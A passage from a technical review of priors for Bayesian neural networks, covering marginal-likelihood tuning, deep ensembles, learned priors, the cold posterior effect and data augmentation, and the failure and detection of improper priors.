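which is a beta-prime distribution with parameters 1 and $p/2 - 2$. It is proper only if $p$ is at least 5. The resulting estimator is both minimax and admissible. With ten outputs, it shrinks an observation near zero by 89% and one of length 40 by about 1%, whereas the fixed Gaussian shrinks both by half.

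This is a good but narrow argument against fixing the scale too firmly. It concerns the output at a single input, with Gaussian noise of known variance, and the hyperprior on the weight variances depends on the length of that input. Coulson and Wells also remove the small probability that a ReLU network outputs exactly zero. Their theorem does not cover classification or predictions at unseen inputs.

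### Choosing the scale by marginal likelihood

A modeller can also use the data to choose the prior variance. The marginal likelihood $p(\mathcal{D})$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior. One can compute it for several prior variances and keep the one with the highest value. In the straight-line model with the single label $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, the label has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1 + \sigma^2$. The marginal likelihood is highest at $\sigma^2 = 3$, which raises the posterior mean from 1 to 1.5.

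With the label $y = 0.5$ instead, the best choice is $\sigma^2 = 0$. The prior then puts all its mass on $w = 0$, so the posterior has no uncertainty about the weight. One observation is an extreme case, and a network has many weights sharing each variance, but the example shows that choosing a prior from the labels can remove uncertainty that should be there. The method also needs a proper prior, because the marginal likelihood under an improper prior has an arbitrary scale.

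Choosing the scale this way is a form of empirical Bayes. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) reviews methods that learn the variance of a Gaussian prior and says that learning it always clearly improves on keeping it fixed.

In a neural network the integral has no formula, so most methods maximise a lower bound on its logarithm. For an approximate posterior $q$, the bound is

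$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The bound is lower than the true value by the error of the approximation. If that error differs between settings, the setting with the highest bound may not have the highest true value.

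In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) demonstrated this on data whose true settings they knew. They drew a function from a network's own prior, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and computed the bound at a range of assumed noise levels. The approximations got worse as the assumed noise got smaller, especially mean-field and similar Gaussian ones, and for those the bound favoured too much noise. Rochussen and Fortuin didn't vary the prior variance, but the same bias could affect it.

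### Deep ensembles as a prior learned from the labels

The marginal likelihood does not require a Gaussian prior. It is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so if the prior can be any distribution, the marginal likelihood is highest when the prior puts all its probability where the likelihood is highest. For the label $y = 2$, that prior is a spike at $w = 2$.

A neural network can have many weight settings that reach the maximum likelihood, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use this to reinterpret deep ensembles. The KL term is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the maximum log-likelihood. It reaches that value exactly when $q$ puts all its probability on maximum-likelihood settings and the prior equals $q$. Training $M$ networks to maximum likelihood and giving each probability $1/M$ produces such a $q$. If this $q$ is also the prior, the ensemble is the exact posterior, because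 the likelihood is the same at all $M$ settings and Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. On this view, a deep ensemble is a Bayesian neural network whose prior comes from the labels.

The mathematics is correct under its assumptions, but the posterior equals the prior, so applying Bayes' rule changes nothing. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that such a prior may be too strong, and that infinitely many priors are equally optimal. One of them puts all its mass on a single trained network, which has no epistemic uncertainty. That prior has the same marginal likelihood as one spread over a varied ensemble, so the marginal likelihood can't explain why the variety helps.

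The proof also assumes that the likelihood has a maximum. A softmax classifier that labels every training example correctly can usually increase the likelihood by scaling up its logits, so this assumption generally requires a limit on the size of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov's older interpretation treats ensemble members as approximate samples from the posterior under an ordinary fixed prior. It is less exact, but its prior does not depend on the labels.

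Ensembles perform well enough that their success needs explaining. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ImageNet and tested whether the networks' epistemic uncertainty was higher on photographs from very different collections. Deep ensembles were among the best methods and clearly beat a single network.

### Priors taken from other data

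Labels from a different dataset can be used to set a prior without double counting. The simplest way is to train the network on a large dataset, call the resulting weights $w_0$, and use $\mathcal{N}(w_0, \sigma^2 I)$ as the prior for the new task. Weight decay then pulls the weights towards $w_0$ instead of zero. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, moving one weight 0.1 from its pretrained value lowers the prior density by a factor of about 7. Rochussen and Fortuin describe a fuller version by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, which uses the entire approximate posterior from the pretraining task as the prior for the next one.

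Unlike a zero-mean prior, a pretrained prior contains information about useful features. It also singles out one of the many equivalent orderings of the hidden units. The main risk is reusing the labelled images from pretraining in the likelihood, which counts them twice and tends to make the model overconfident.

Rochussen and Fortuin learn the prior from a collection of related datasets, which they call tasks. The method works as follows:

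1. Give the weights coming into each unit a Gaussian prior, with a mean and covariance to be learned.
2. Split each task into context examples, which the model conditions on, and target examples, which it has to predict.
3. For each layer, pass every context example through a small helper network. Its outputs are a guess at what each unit should compute for that example and a noise level for the guess.
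4. Treat these guesses as data. Given the weights sampled for the earlier layers, each layer is now an ordinary linear regression with an exact Gaussian posterior.
5. Adjust the priors and the helper networks together to increase the log probability of the target labels plus the ELBO on the context, averaged over tasks.

They trained it on families of sawtooth functions, step functions and synthetic heartbeat traces. Functions drawn from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. When they treated each MNIST image as a function from pixel position to brightness, many draws from the prior were recognisable digits. These priors are all Gaussian within each unit, so a Gaussian can encode very specific beliefs about functions if its means and covariances are right. The default prior is limited because all its means are zero and all its weights are independent.

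The method needs related datasets to learn from, and it can overfit when there are few. One test used abalone measurements, with males and females as the two training tasks and infants as the test task. A fully learned prior overfitted, and the best results came from learning 80% of the prior and leaving the rest at standard settings. In a second test, on single-cell gene expression with ten training tasks, learning 50% of the prior worked best.

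### What careful sampling found

Fortuin and colleagues tested whether these alternatives predict better by running stochastic-gradient sampling with five chains for every combination of prior, network and temperature. Each chain made 2,700 passes through the training data.

In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed Laplace and Student-t priors gave lower test error and better likelihood than the Gaussian at $T = 1$ on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed. The results for uncertainty were mixed. On FashionMNIST, for example, heavy tails improved calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) but worsened the detection of novel inputs.

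Heavy-tailed priors did not help in convolutional networks, although the weights of a trained convolutional network were also heavy-tailed. At $T = 1$ the priors performed about equally, and at lower temperatures the heavy-tailed ones did worse. The correlated Gaussian did better than the independent one, slightly on the two simpler datasets and more clearly for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at low temperatures. This improvement at low temperatures made the ResNet's cold posterior effect larger. Copying the statistics of trained weights is therefore an unreliable way to find a good prior, and improving a prior need not remove the cold posterior effect.

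Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, think that even the result for fully connected networks is weak evidence about cold posteriors, because the cold posterior effect that heavy-tailed priors removed on FashionMNIST was only about 0.25% in test accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues compared priors using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes errors in the approximation less of a worry. They trained a text classifier on film reviews with three zero-centred priors and got the following results:

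| Prior on the weights | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1/40 | 86.6% | −0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, variances 1/40 and 1/160 | 86.3% | −0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic, variance 1/40 | 86.9% | −0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian, did slightly better, but with only 80 samples from one chain for each prior, the order could easily be due to chance. Izmailov and colleagues also varied the variance of the Gaussian. Very small variances hurt performance, but a wide range of larger ones worked well on both the reviews and CIFAR-10. They suggest that a wide prior makes each sampled network very confident, but that the networks disagree, so their average can still be well calibrated. For some test images, the probability of the correct label switched between near 1 and near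 0 over the course of the chain.

Changing the approximation made a bigger difference. On CIFAR-10, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 89.6% accuracy, a deep ensemble 88.5% and mean-field variational inference 86.5%. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the architecture matters much more than the details of the weight prior. This conclusion is fair for the priors they tried, which were all centred on zero with independent weights, but they did not test any learned prior or any as heavy-tailed as the Student-t distributions Fortuin and colleagues used.

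### Data augmentation and the cold posterior

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation because the effect disappeared when they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation turned off. In Izmailov's experiments on film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of any temperature they tried. Fortuin and colleagues also found that the effect in their ResNet almost vanished without augmentation.

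Kapoor and colleagues worked out why augmentation might have this effect. Suppose there are $K$ possible alterations $t_1, \dots, t_K$ of each image, such as flips and crops. At each training step, stochastic-gradient sampling picks one alteration at random for each image. Averaged over these random choices, the gradient of the log posterior is

$$\nabla \log p(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla \log p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big).$$

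This average determines the distribution the sampler settles into. Moving the factor $1/K$ inside the logarithm turns it into a power, so the sampler's target is

$$p_{\text{aug}}(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big)^{1/K}.$$

Each image contributes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives its label across the $K$ versions. With two versions and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the image contributes 0.6, whereas treating the versions as separate examples would give $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. The geometric mean raises that product to the power $1/K$, which makes the likelihood warm, with a temperature of $K$. Sampling at $T = 1/K$ would cancel the exponent.

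How much this weakens the evidence depends on how closely the network's predictions for the different versions are related. If every alteration returned the image unchanged, the $K$ factors would multiply back to the original likelihood. If the predictions were unrelated, each original image would count for $1/K$ of an example. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the unrelated case with a Gaussian process, which fits the original points less closely as $K$ goes from 1 to 4 to 10. In the earlier Gaussian process example, with one label of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior mean at the training input would fall from 0.91 to 0.71 to 0.5 for the same values of $K$. Flips and crops of a photograph are somewhere between these extremes.

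For the same reason, $T = 1/K$ is not a general fix. With identical copies, it would count one label $K$ times. Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021) had already warned in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that altered copies are not independent data. Their likelihood avoids the problem by averaging the network's outputs over all versions of an image before comparing the result with the label. They still found a cold posterior effect with augmentation, but none without it. Since their likelihood does not contain the exponent $1/K$, that exponent can't be the whole explanation.

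Kapoor and colleagues have a second explanation that could cover this case. The labels in CIFAR-10 contain almost no noise, but the softmax likelihood can't be set to reflect that, and cooling partly makes up for it. With augmentation and a softmax likelihood, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did best at $T = 10^{-3}$. A Dirichlet prior on the class probabilities, which can represent low label noise directly, gave nearly its best results at $T = 1$.

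In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci and colleagues also responded to Izmailov's result. They agreed that augmentation can produce the cold posterior effect, but not that it is necessary. They tested other possible causes, including curation, an idea from Laurence Aitchison. If a dataset includes an image only when $H$ labellers all agree, the probability of seeing that label is the single-labeller probability raised to the power $H$. An ordinary likelihood leaves out this power, and cooling to $T = 1/H$ restores it. Noci and colleagues could produce the effect by curating data artificially, but they found none in a real curated dataset. In a separate experiment on the relative influence of the prior and the likelihood, they linked the effect strongly to the prior.

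Kapoor and colleagues dispute part of this. According to them, Noci and colleagues hold that augmentation explains the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 but not on the film reviews, where Izmailov's more exact sampling found no effect. The different samplers may explain that disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the effect can have many causes, and add that since every realistic model is somewhat wrong, there is no reason to expect $T = 1$ to be exactly best. That seems right, and it means a cold posterior effect is poor evidence against any particular prior.

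### Four priors and seven approximations

Most people lack the compute for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so it is more practical to ask whether the prior matters under the approximations they actually use. Cheng and colleagues tested this by combining each of four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy) with each of seven approximate methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used small convolutional networks for the first two datasets and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, without data augmentation.

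For every combination they varied the temperature in logarithmic steps from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, where a Gaussian posterior is about 3,000 times narrower than at $T = 1$ and is practically a single setting of the weights. They tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size separately for each combination and ran three random seeds. They measured accuracy, likelihood, calibration error and the root Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The baseline was ordinary training with weight decay.

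The prior family made almost no difference. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves of the four priors largely overlapped at every temperature, even though the Cauchy distribution has far heavier tails than the Gaussian. The other measures showed some separation, most visibly for one particle method on FashionMNIST, but the gaps between methods were much larger:

| Method | How it represents the posterior | Effect of cooling | Performance |
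|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | An independent Gaussian for each weight | Pronounced improvement | Weakest overall, even at the best temperatures |
| Linearised Laplace | A Gaussian around one trained network, with predictions linear in the weights | Varies | Slightly better accuracy, good likelihood, poor calibration |
| SVGD, WGD | Several networks, pushed apart in weight space | Little change | Strong, often matching or beating the baseline |
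| Function-space SVGD and WGD | Several networks, pushed apart in their predictions | Slight improvement | Strong |

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then comparing simple priors. They suggest starting with ensemble-like methods, especially WGD (Wasserstein gradient descent) or its function-space version, at a low temperature.

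The advice is sensible for anyone using these methods, but the experiment has limits, several of which they point out. They fixed the scale and other parameters of each prior in advance, so a better-tuned Student-t might have done better. They tested only simple families with independent weights, not correlated, pretrained or learned priors. They also tuned for validation accuracy, which can leave the uncertainty estimates poor, and they attribute to this the odd spikes in the Laplace method's likelihood and calibration curves.

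All the networks were convolutional, so the result doesn't contradict the main positive finding for heavy tails. Fortuin and colleagues had found that heavy tails helped in fully connected networks but not in convolutional ones.

Approximate inference may also hide the effect of the prior. In mean-field inference the approximate posterior is Gaussian whatever the prior is, so a heavy-tailed prior can only change the means and variances of those Gaussians. Cheng and colleagues note that Fortuin's supplementary experiments with mean-field inference showed little sensitivity to the prior. Such a weak effect may mean that the approximation can't reflect the differences between priors.

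### A bigger change of prior

Learning the prior from related tasks is a much larger change than swapping one zero-centred distribution for another. Rochussen and Fortuin compared their learned priors with the standard Gaussian under six inference methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and mean-field variational inference. They tested them on three kinds of synthetic function and on a real problem, predicting rainfall around Switzerland from location and temperature. In the rainfall test they removed every observation inside Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior.

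The learned prior almost always improved the predictions, regardless of the inference method. The methods still differed considerably from one another under the learned prior, so the choice of approximation still mattered. Because these priors were learned from many related datasets, the comparison shows how much a weight prior can help when it can draw on a lot of relevant information. Someone with a single dataset and no related tasks can't use this method, and Rochussen and Fortuin consider finding a good prior in that case an unsolved problem.

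## Checking that an improper prior leaves a usable posterior

Someone with a single dataset and no related tasks may want a prior that expresses no preference among weight values. The obvious candidate is a flat prior, $p(w) = c$, which gives every value of a weight the same density. Its integral over the real line is infinite for any $c > 0$, so it is not a probability distribution. Any prior density with an infinite integral is called improper.

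Statisticians use improper priors anyway, partly because several standard methods for choosing a prior without relying on personal opinion lead to them. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, list methods based on invariance, on Fisher information (a measure of how precisely the data can determine a parameter) and on reference priors, which maximise the information the data are expected to provide. Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, point out that an improper reference prior cannot be sampled, which rules out a prior predictive check, and that its posterior may also be improper.

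### When a flat prior is harmless

Bayes' rule often works with an improper prior because the arbitrary constant $c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Suppose the unknown $w$ is the mean of a Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$, and there is one observation $y$. Under the proper prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \nu^2)$ the posterior is

$$\mathcal{N}\left(\frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2}\, y,\; \Big(\frac{1}{\nu^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}\right).$$

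The prior shrinks the estimate towards zero. As $\nu$ grows, the shrinkage disappears and the posterior approaches $\mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2)$, the same posterior that a flat prior gives directly. In the straight-line model with label 2 at $x = 1$, the flat prior gives $\mathcal{N}(2, 1)$, whereas the standard Gaussian prior gave $\mathcal{N}(1, \tfrac12)$.

A flat prior can make a better machine-learning model. An ordinary Gaussian process returns to its prior mean away from the data. Ambrogioni (2024), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, removes this behaviour by adding a constant to the kernel and letting it go to infinity, which amounts to a flat prior on the overall level of the function. With the kernel $-|x - x'|$ plus such a constant, one label of 1 at $x = 0$ and noise variance 0.1, the posterior mean in this limit is 1 everywhere and the variance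 is $0.1 + 2|x|$. In the earlier example with a squared-exponential kernel, the mean was almost 0 by $x = 3$. In a test on forecasting stock prices, three improper kernels had negative log-likelihoods between 3.9 and 10.3 (lower is better), compared with 74 to 76 for three ordinary ones.

This works because a single observation is enough to fix the level. With several weights, the data may leave some combination of them unconstrained. If the model is $y = w_1 + w_2 + \varepsilon$, raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount doesn't change the likelihood, which therefore has an infinitely long ridge, and a flat prior gives an improper posterior. A linear model with more weights than examples always has such ridges. They also leave some input-dependent priors undefined, as a later section explains.

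### The check itself

The posterior is usable only if the normalising integral is finite:

$$Z = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw < \infty.$$

For a classifier with a proper prior this is automatic, because the likelihood never exceeds 1. With an improper prior someone has to check it on paper:

1. Write prior times likelihood as a function of all the weights.
2. Find any point where the prior density is infinite, and integrate over a small region around it.
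3. Look for ways to send weights to infinity while the product stays away from zero. Try single weights, groups of weights that grow together, and layers that grow while others shrink.
4. If the product stays above some positive number over a region of infinite volume, the posterior is improper.
5. To show that the posterior is proper, find an upper bound on the product that has a finite integral.

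Step 5 is usually the hard one, since the product of the prior and the likelihood can shrink in every direction and still have an infinite integral. For example, the function $1/(1 + r^2)$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, has a finite integral along any line through the origin but an infinite integral over a plane, because the circles at distance $r$ get longer as $r$ grows. With a million weights, the product has to fall faster than roughly $r^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ for its integral to be finite.

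A finite integral is only the first requirement. A proper posterior can still have what Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call strong inconsistency. For example, an event might have posterior probability above 0.6 for every possible dataset, but probability below 0.4 for every possible value of the parameter. This can't happen under a proper prior, because both numbers average to the same overall probability, but it can under an improper one, even when every posterior is proper. They prove that such a posterior stays at least a fixed distance, on average over datasets, from the posterior of any proper prior. So the improper prior can't be defended in the usual way, as a limit of proper priors.

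### Logistic regression with one weight

Let the probability of a positive label be $1/(1 + e^{-wx})$, put a flat prior on $w$, and observe one positive example at $x = 1$. The likelihood rises towards 1 as $w$ grows, so

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}\, dw = \infty.$$

Now add a negative example, also at $x = 1$. The product of the two likelihoods is the derivative of the logistic function, which gives

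$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{w}}\, dw = \left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}\right]_{-\infty}^{\infty} = 1.$$

The posterior is now proper, with mean 0 and variance $\pi^2/3$. In general, with $k$ positive and $m$ negative examples at $x = 1$, the integral is finite as long as $k$ and $m$ are both at least 1, and the predicted probability of another positive is $k/(k + m)$.

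Having both classes in the dataset doesn't guarantee a proper posterior when the inputs differ. If the positive example is at $x = 1$ and the negative one at $x = -1$, a large $w$ fits both, and the integral is infinite again. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* uses this situation, called complete separation, as a standard example of an improper posterior and recommends always using proper priors.

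Neural network classifiers can usually separate their training data. Once a network labels every training example correctly, scaling up its logits keeps raising the likelihood. The same is true for all sufficiently similar settings of the last layer, which together fill a cone of infinite volume. The posterior is therefore improper for any network that can fit its training labels perfectly, even if only the last layer has a flat prior. With a softmax, adding the same number to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so flat priors on the output biases give an infinite integral whatever the labels.

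Replacing the flat prior with a very wide proper one makes the posterior proper, but the predictions may still be more confident than most people would want. After the single positive example at $x = 1$, the predicted probability of another positive there is 0.59 under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, 0.92 with standard deviation 10, and 0.9992 with standard deviation 1,000.

### The log-uniform prior of variational dropout

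An improper prior became popular in deep learning through dropout, a training technique that multiplies the inputs of a layer by random noise. Diederik Kingma and colleagues reinterpreted the version with Gaussian noise as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network. They wanted the noise to be the only regulariser, so they needed a prior whose KL term did not depend on the means of the approximate posterior. The only prior that has this property is

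$$p(w) = \frac{C}{|w|},$$

which is flat in $\log |w|$. It gives the same mass to weights between 0.001 and 0.01 as to weights between 10 and 100.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, show that this prior fails at both ends. Near zero, the argument needs only a likelihood that is continuous and positive at $w = 0$, which is true of ordinary networks. The likelihood then stays above some $r > 0$ on a small interval $(-\delta, \delta)$, and the integral over that interval is at least

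$$\int_{-\delta}^{\delta} \frac{C r}{|w|}\, dw = \infty.$$

At the other end, they use logistic regression with one positive example at $x = 1$. For any $k > 0$,

$$\int_k^{\infty} \frac{C}{w} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}\, dw \;>\; \frac{C}{1 + e^{-k}} \int_k^{\infty} \frac{dw}{w} = \infty.$$

Adding a negative example at $x = 1$ would remove the divergence at infinity, as it did for the flat prior. More data can't remove the divergence at zero, because the likelihood at $w = 0$ is positive for any finite set of labels.

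Other researchers had proposed truncating the prior so that $|w|$ lies between $e^a$ and $e^b$. This makes the integrals finite, but the posterior then depends on the bounds. For the single positive example, the posterior mean of $w$ is close to $e^b/(b - a)$ when $b$ is large. With $a = -5$ and $b = 5$ it is about 15, and with $a = -10$ and $b = 10$ it is about 1,100. Keeping $b = 5$ and lowering $a$ to $-50$ reduces it to 2.7. Hron and colleagues show that the mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the two bounds are widened. Widening both at the same rate corresponds to changing the precision of the computer's number format, which should not affect the conclusion.

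The same prior was already present in an older method. The relevance vector machine, which Michael Tipping introduced in 2001, gives each regression coefficient $\beta$ a Gaussian prior with its own precision (inverse variance) $\lambda$. One version of the model puts a prior proportional to $1/\lambda$ on the precision. Averaging over $\lambda$ gives

$$\int_0^{\infty} \sqrt{\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda \beta^2 / 2}\, \frac{d\lambda}{\lambda} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|\beta|},$$

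which is the log-uniform prior again. Dixit and Roy (2020), in *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models*, prove that this version has an improper posterior, as does a variant with a flat prior on $\lambda$. The method had been popular for nearly two decades by then. They also show that a proper gamma prior on each precision repairs the model, and that the noise variance can keep an improper prior under mild conditions.

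### A flat prior on a ReLU network

Take the network $f(x) = v \max(0, ux)$ with flat priors on $u$ and $v$. When $u$ is positive, the function depends only on the product $q = uv$, so the likelihood is some function $L(q)$. Changing variables from $v$ to $q$ gives

$$\int_0^{\infty} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} L(uv)\, dv\, du = \int_0^{\infty} \frac{du}{u} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} L(q)\, dq = \infty.$$

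The first factor is infinite whatever the data, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units described earlier allows $u$ to be doubled and $v$ halved indefinitely.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that the volume of weight space around a good solution can't explain why networks generalise. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant has infinite volume, provided neither layer is zero. If the layers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights, multiplying the first by $\alpha$ and dividing the second by $\alpha$ multiplies volumes by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by $2^{77{,}400}$. When $n_1 = n_2$, repeated rescaling instead produces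 infinitely many separate regions of equal volume. Because the loss is nearly constant, the likelihood stays above a positive number, so by step 4 the posterior is improper. The result extends to deeper networks, and *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) gives the scaling rules for networks that mix convolutional and fully connected layers.

Restricting the weights to a large box again makes the posterior depend on the size of the box. In the two-weight network, let $u$ and $v$ lie between $-R$ and $R$, and observe the label 2 at $x = 1$ with noise variance 1. If $u$ is negative, the unit is off and the output is zero for any $v$, so half the box predicts zero. That half fits the label poorly but has a large volume. With $R = 10$, the posterior probability that the unit is off is 73%, and the predicted mean at $x = 1$ is 0.51. With $R = 100$, the probability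 is 99% and the predicted mean is 0.015. As the box grows, the posterior moves to the region with the most volume, almost regardless of the label. The same mechanism applies to real networks, but the effect would be weaker because they have many units and varied inputs.

A Gaussian prior removes the divergence because its density drops steeply as rescaling makes the two weights unequal. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point about whole layers, where the Gaussian favours settings in which every layer has the same norm.

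### Flat, truncated and Jeffreys priors for networks

Herbert Lee's *Priors for Neural Networks* reviews his results on these priors for small regression networks with sigmoid units. Sigmoid units don't have the scaling symmetry of ReLU units, but a flat prior still fails, for two reasons.

The likelihood may not fall to zero as the weights grow, for two reasons. The first is linear dependence between hidden units. If two units compute the same thing at every training input, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their output weights, so it has a ridge. The second is that a sigmoid unit turns into a step function when its input weights are very large. Making those weights larger still changes nothing at the training inputs, so the likelihood levels off at a positive constant.

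Lee's remedy is to restrict the flat prior to input weights smaller than some large bound $D$ and exclude settings where the hidden units are too close to linearly dependent, which guarantees a proper posterior. Lee argues that the truncation matters little because the excluded functions are numerically indistinguishable from ones that remain, and shows that the restricted and unrestricted versions agree asymptotically. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) also describes truncated flat priors as typically sufficient, but adds that the right bounds depend on the network's weight symmetries.

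The argument about indistinguishable functions is weaker than it looks when the dataset is small. A larger bound $D$ on the weights may add no new functions, but it increases the posterior share of weight settings that produce step-like functions. In logistic regression with one positive example at $x = 1$ and a flat prior on $|w| < D$, raising $D$ from 10 to 100 raises the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.99 at $x = 1$ and from 0.62 to 0.93 at $x = 0.1$. The bound is therefore a prior assumption, and a modeller who picks one should vary it and check how the predictions change.

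Another weakness of a flat prior is that it stops being flat when the model is reparameterized. The Jeffreys prior, which is the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, avoids this because it gives the same answer under any smooth change of parameters. For a neural network, the determinant depends on the training inputs, so the prior does too. Lee derives two versions, one that treats all the parameters together and one that treats each class of parameter separately, and shows that both give improper posteriors unless truncated.

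Lee also compared priors on a real example, predicting ozone concentration from the day of the year. A weight-decay prior and one proper hierarchical prior produced smooth curves. The flat and Jeffreys priors, and a second hierarchical prior that Lee set to shrink very little, followed more of the variation in the data. The comparison depends on Lee's settings, as he points out, and does not measure accuracy, but it shows that a supposedly uninformative prior has its own effect on the fit.

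Lee also describes a compromise that works for regression. It puts flat priors on the output weights, where the model is an ordinary linear regression, and Gaussian priors on the input weights. For the reason given above, this would not work for a classifier that can fit all its labels.

### How software hides the fault

None of the common ways of fitting a network has to compute $Z$, so an infinite $Z$ produces no error message.

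Ordinary training stops when its budget runs out, even if the weights are still growing. With the flat prior and one positive example at $x = 1$, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches $w \approx 6.9$ after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, and $w$ would keep growing without limit. A Laplace approximation at the stopping point gives a finite standard deviation from the curvature there, about 32 after a thousand steps and 1,000 after a million, so either result looks legitimate even though the posterior is improper.

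Variational inference also returns finite numbers. For a Gaussian approximation with standard deviation $s$, a flat prior contributes only $\log s$ to the objective, plus a constant that the software drops. The objective has no maximum in this example, but increasing $s$ tenfold gains at most 2.3, so the optimiser can appear to have converged. For the log-uniform prior, Hron and colleagues show that the KL term is finite up to a constant and depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation of each weight's approximate posterior. The KL term pushes this ratio towards zero, while the likelihood pushes the weights towards a good fit. The variational objective cancels the faults of the true posterior, which may be why the method works well in practice.

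Despite that success, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) concludes that the procedure is a form of penalised maximum likelihood rather than Bayesian inference, so its uncertainty estimates lack their usual meaning. The Bayesian argument also can't explain why the method sets so many weights to nearly zero. These problems may not matter to a practitioner who only wants a smaller network, but they do matter to anyone relying on the uncertainty estimates.

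In the logistic example, the density is nearly constant for large $w$, so a sampler there moves like a random walk. With steps of size 1, $w$ will typically be around 100 after ten thousand steps and around 1,000 after a million. This drift can be much harder to see in higher dimensions. Hobert and Casella studied the problem in the 1990s in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling*, and Dixit and Roy cite their finding that draws from an improper posterior may seem perfectly reasonable.

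Dixit and Roy also warn that the usual Monte Carlo averages converge to zero when the posterior is improper. This applies to quantities with a finite integral against the unnormalised posterior. For example, the share of time the sampler spends in a region of finite mass shrinks to zero, but possibly too slowly for anyone to notice. It can't apply to every quantity, because the predicted probabilities in a two-class problem always sum to 1, so their averages can't both converge to zero.

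Standard diagnostics can miss an improper posterior. In the forum post *Simple Example of an Improper Posterior Without Warnings from Stan*, a user gave the sampling program Stan a density proportional to $(1 - a)^{-1.5}$ on the interval from 0 to 1. This density has infinite mass near 1, but Stan returned 36,000 draws with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.00. The statistic that compares independent runs was exactly 1, its ideal value, and the effective sample size was above 13,000.

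Rerunning the model with wider bounds or a wider prior would quickly reveal the problem with the flat priors above. This test is less reliable for the log-uniform prior, whose mass grows only with the logarithm of the bounds. Dixit and Roy advise establishing propriety by theory before drawing any conclusions. *Bayesian Graphical Models under Positivity Constraints* (2026) does this for a prior with improper components, proving that the normalising constant is finite before the analysis. The same check matters in the next section, where a Dirichlet density that looks proper on class probabilities may be improper on the weights.

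### Why model comparison breaks

Even when the posterior is proper, an improper prior usually rules out comparing models by their marginal likelihood $Z$. The prior's arbitrary constant $c$ cancels in the posterior but not in $Z$, which equals $c$ times some number. Martino and Llorente (2026) call that number "fake evidence" in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*.

A very wide proper prior doesn't help. In the straight-line model with $y = 2$ at $x = 1$ and noise variance 1, the marginal likelihood under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $s$ is the density of $\mathcal{N}(0, 1 + s^2)$ at 2:

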